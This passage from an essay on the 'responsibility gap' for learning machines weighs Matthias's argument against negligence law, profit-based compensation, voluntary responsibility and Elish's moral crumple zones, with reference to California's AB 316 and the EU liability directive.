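6. So there will be more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His main example of the third premise is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

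The third premise fits some of the earlier cases better than others. Most language models don't learn while people use them, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Tay did learn from its users, and MJ Rathbun could edit its own personality file. But Matthias also says that people can't read what a neural network has learned and can only test it and watch how it behaves. That is still largely true of every large model.

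The fourth premise is the weakest. Matthias includes cases where supervision is impossible "for economic reasons", but then a company could create a responsibility gap by deciding not to pay for supervisors. His example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist is stronger, because nobody would need the machine if a specialist could check every result.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

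Negligence law offers one reply to Matthias, because it keeps his first premise but requires less control than he does. A careless person can be liable without knowing which harm will happen, or when, as long as they could have foreseen harm of that kind and taken reasonable steps against it. The maker of the lift couldn't have predicted the wait on the 34th floor that morning, but it knew that its lifts learn by making mistakes and that some mistakes would leave people waiting. It could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the program has learned.

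Matthias dismisses statistics of this sort in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But it seems a very useful answer, because a manufacturer with 10,000 such lifts knows that about 300 will do worse and can plan for those without knowing which they are. Miller and colleagues made much the same point about Tay.

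In another footnote, Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It is the main point in most of the earlier cases, because Microsoft, Mismatch and MJ Rathbun's operator chose to release a system without adequate checks, even if they didn't choose its particular words.

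AB 316 affects Matthias's third premise, because a defendant in California can no longer use the machine's independence as a defence in itself, even if the machine really did act independently. The law doesn't affect the first premise, because defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. So a responsibility gap can still arise if a careful company's system does something that no reasonable person would have expected. The injured person then gets no compensation unless some form of strict liability applies.

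Matthias accepts that ordinary accidents can also cause harm that is nobody's fault. If a Mars rover falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. The worry is that learning machines will cause much more of this kind of harm.

### Paying because you profit

Another reply is that the first premise doesn't apply to compensation. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, wrote that "those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks". Suppose a product has ten million users and, despite every precaution, injures ten people a year at a cost of $100,000 each. The company could cover the whole loss by charging each user ten cents more a year. If it doesn't pay, the ten injured people bear the loss for a product that benefits everyone else.

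This is a good argument for compensation, but it gives no reason to blame anyone. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes compensation and blame hard to separate. A court can order a blameless company to pay without doing it much injustice, particularly if the company knew the rule in advance and could buy insurance. Condemning the company's engineers as wrongdoers would require a different argument.

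The argument from benefit also works less well for people who make no money. MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have gained little except something interesting to watch. If a diagnostic machine mainly benefits a poor district with no specialists, the argument suggests that the public should pay for its mistakes, perhaps through an insurance fund.

The EU directive largely follows this reasoning, since it makes businesses pay without proof of fault and exempts free software that doesn't come from a business. AB 316 doesn't follow it, although the bill's supporters used the argument. The Initiative itself acknowledged that the bill doesn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

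### Taking responsibility without fault

People also take responsibility when they have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Other people will rightly tell him he isn't to blame, but they would think something was wrong with him if he felt only what a bystander feels and drove on. The philosopher Susan Wolf later argued that it is a virtue to accept responsibility for the harm one causes, even beyond the blame one deserves.

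The maker of a program can do the same. Even if Kazemi could not have foreseen his bot's first transphobic joke, he could still apologise for it and fix the bot. This partly answers Matthias, because the injured person gets an explanation and a repair even if blaming the maker would be unfair.

Nobody has to take responsibility, and the people who most need to may be the least willing. Those who say they take it may not mean much by it. Peter Lee, for example, took "full responsibility" for Tay without explaining how its worst tweets came about.

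Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a stricter version in 2015 for autonomous weapons. A person of high rank would agree beforehand to accept blame and punishment for anything the weapon did wrong. That would give this person a strong reason to be careful about using it. But if the volunteer couldn't have prevented the harm, punishing them is the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid. Organisations might also choose someone expendable.

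### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system often gets the blame without volunteering for it, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then gave them control in an emergency. Elish objected that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to the system that had put them in that position.

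Her warning applies to several of the earlier cases. AI Dungeon's players lost their accounts over passages the model wrote. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page, which would have made a grieving customer responsible for the accuracy of the airline's website. The warning also applies to the popular remedy of having a person watch the output. If Mismatch had hired someone to watch its sitcom at four in the morning, that person would have had about a second to cut the sound, and might well have been fired over Larry's monologue.

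AB 316 could add to this problem, because it covers people who "used" AI. A nurse who follows the advice of her hospital's AI system counts as a user. If an injured patient sued her, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the system caused the harm on its own. The patient would more likely sue the hospital, which has more money and is normally liable for what its staff do. But if the nurse were sued, she could show that the hospital had chosen a bad system and given her only forty seconds to check each recommendation. After the business groups complained, the Senate added a clause that expressly protects her right to do this.
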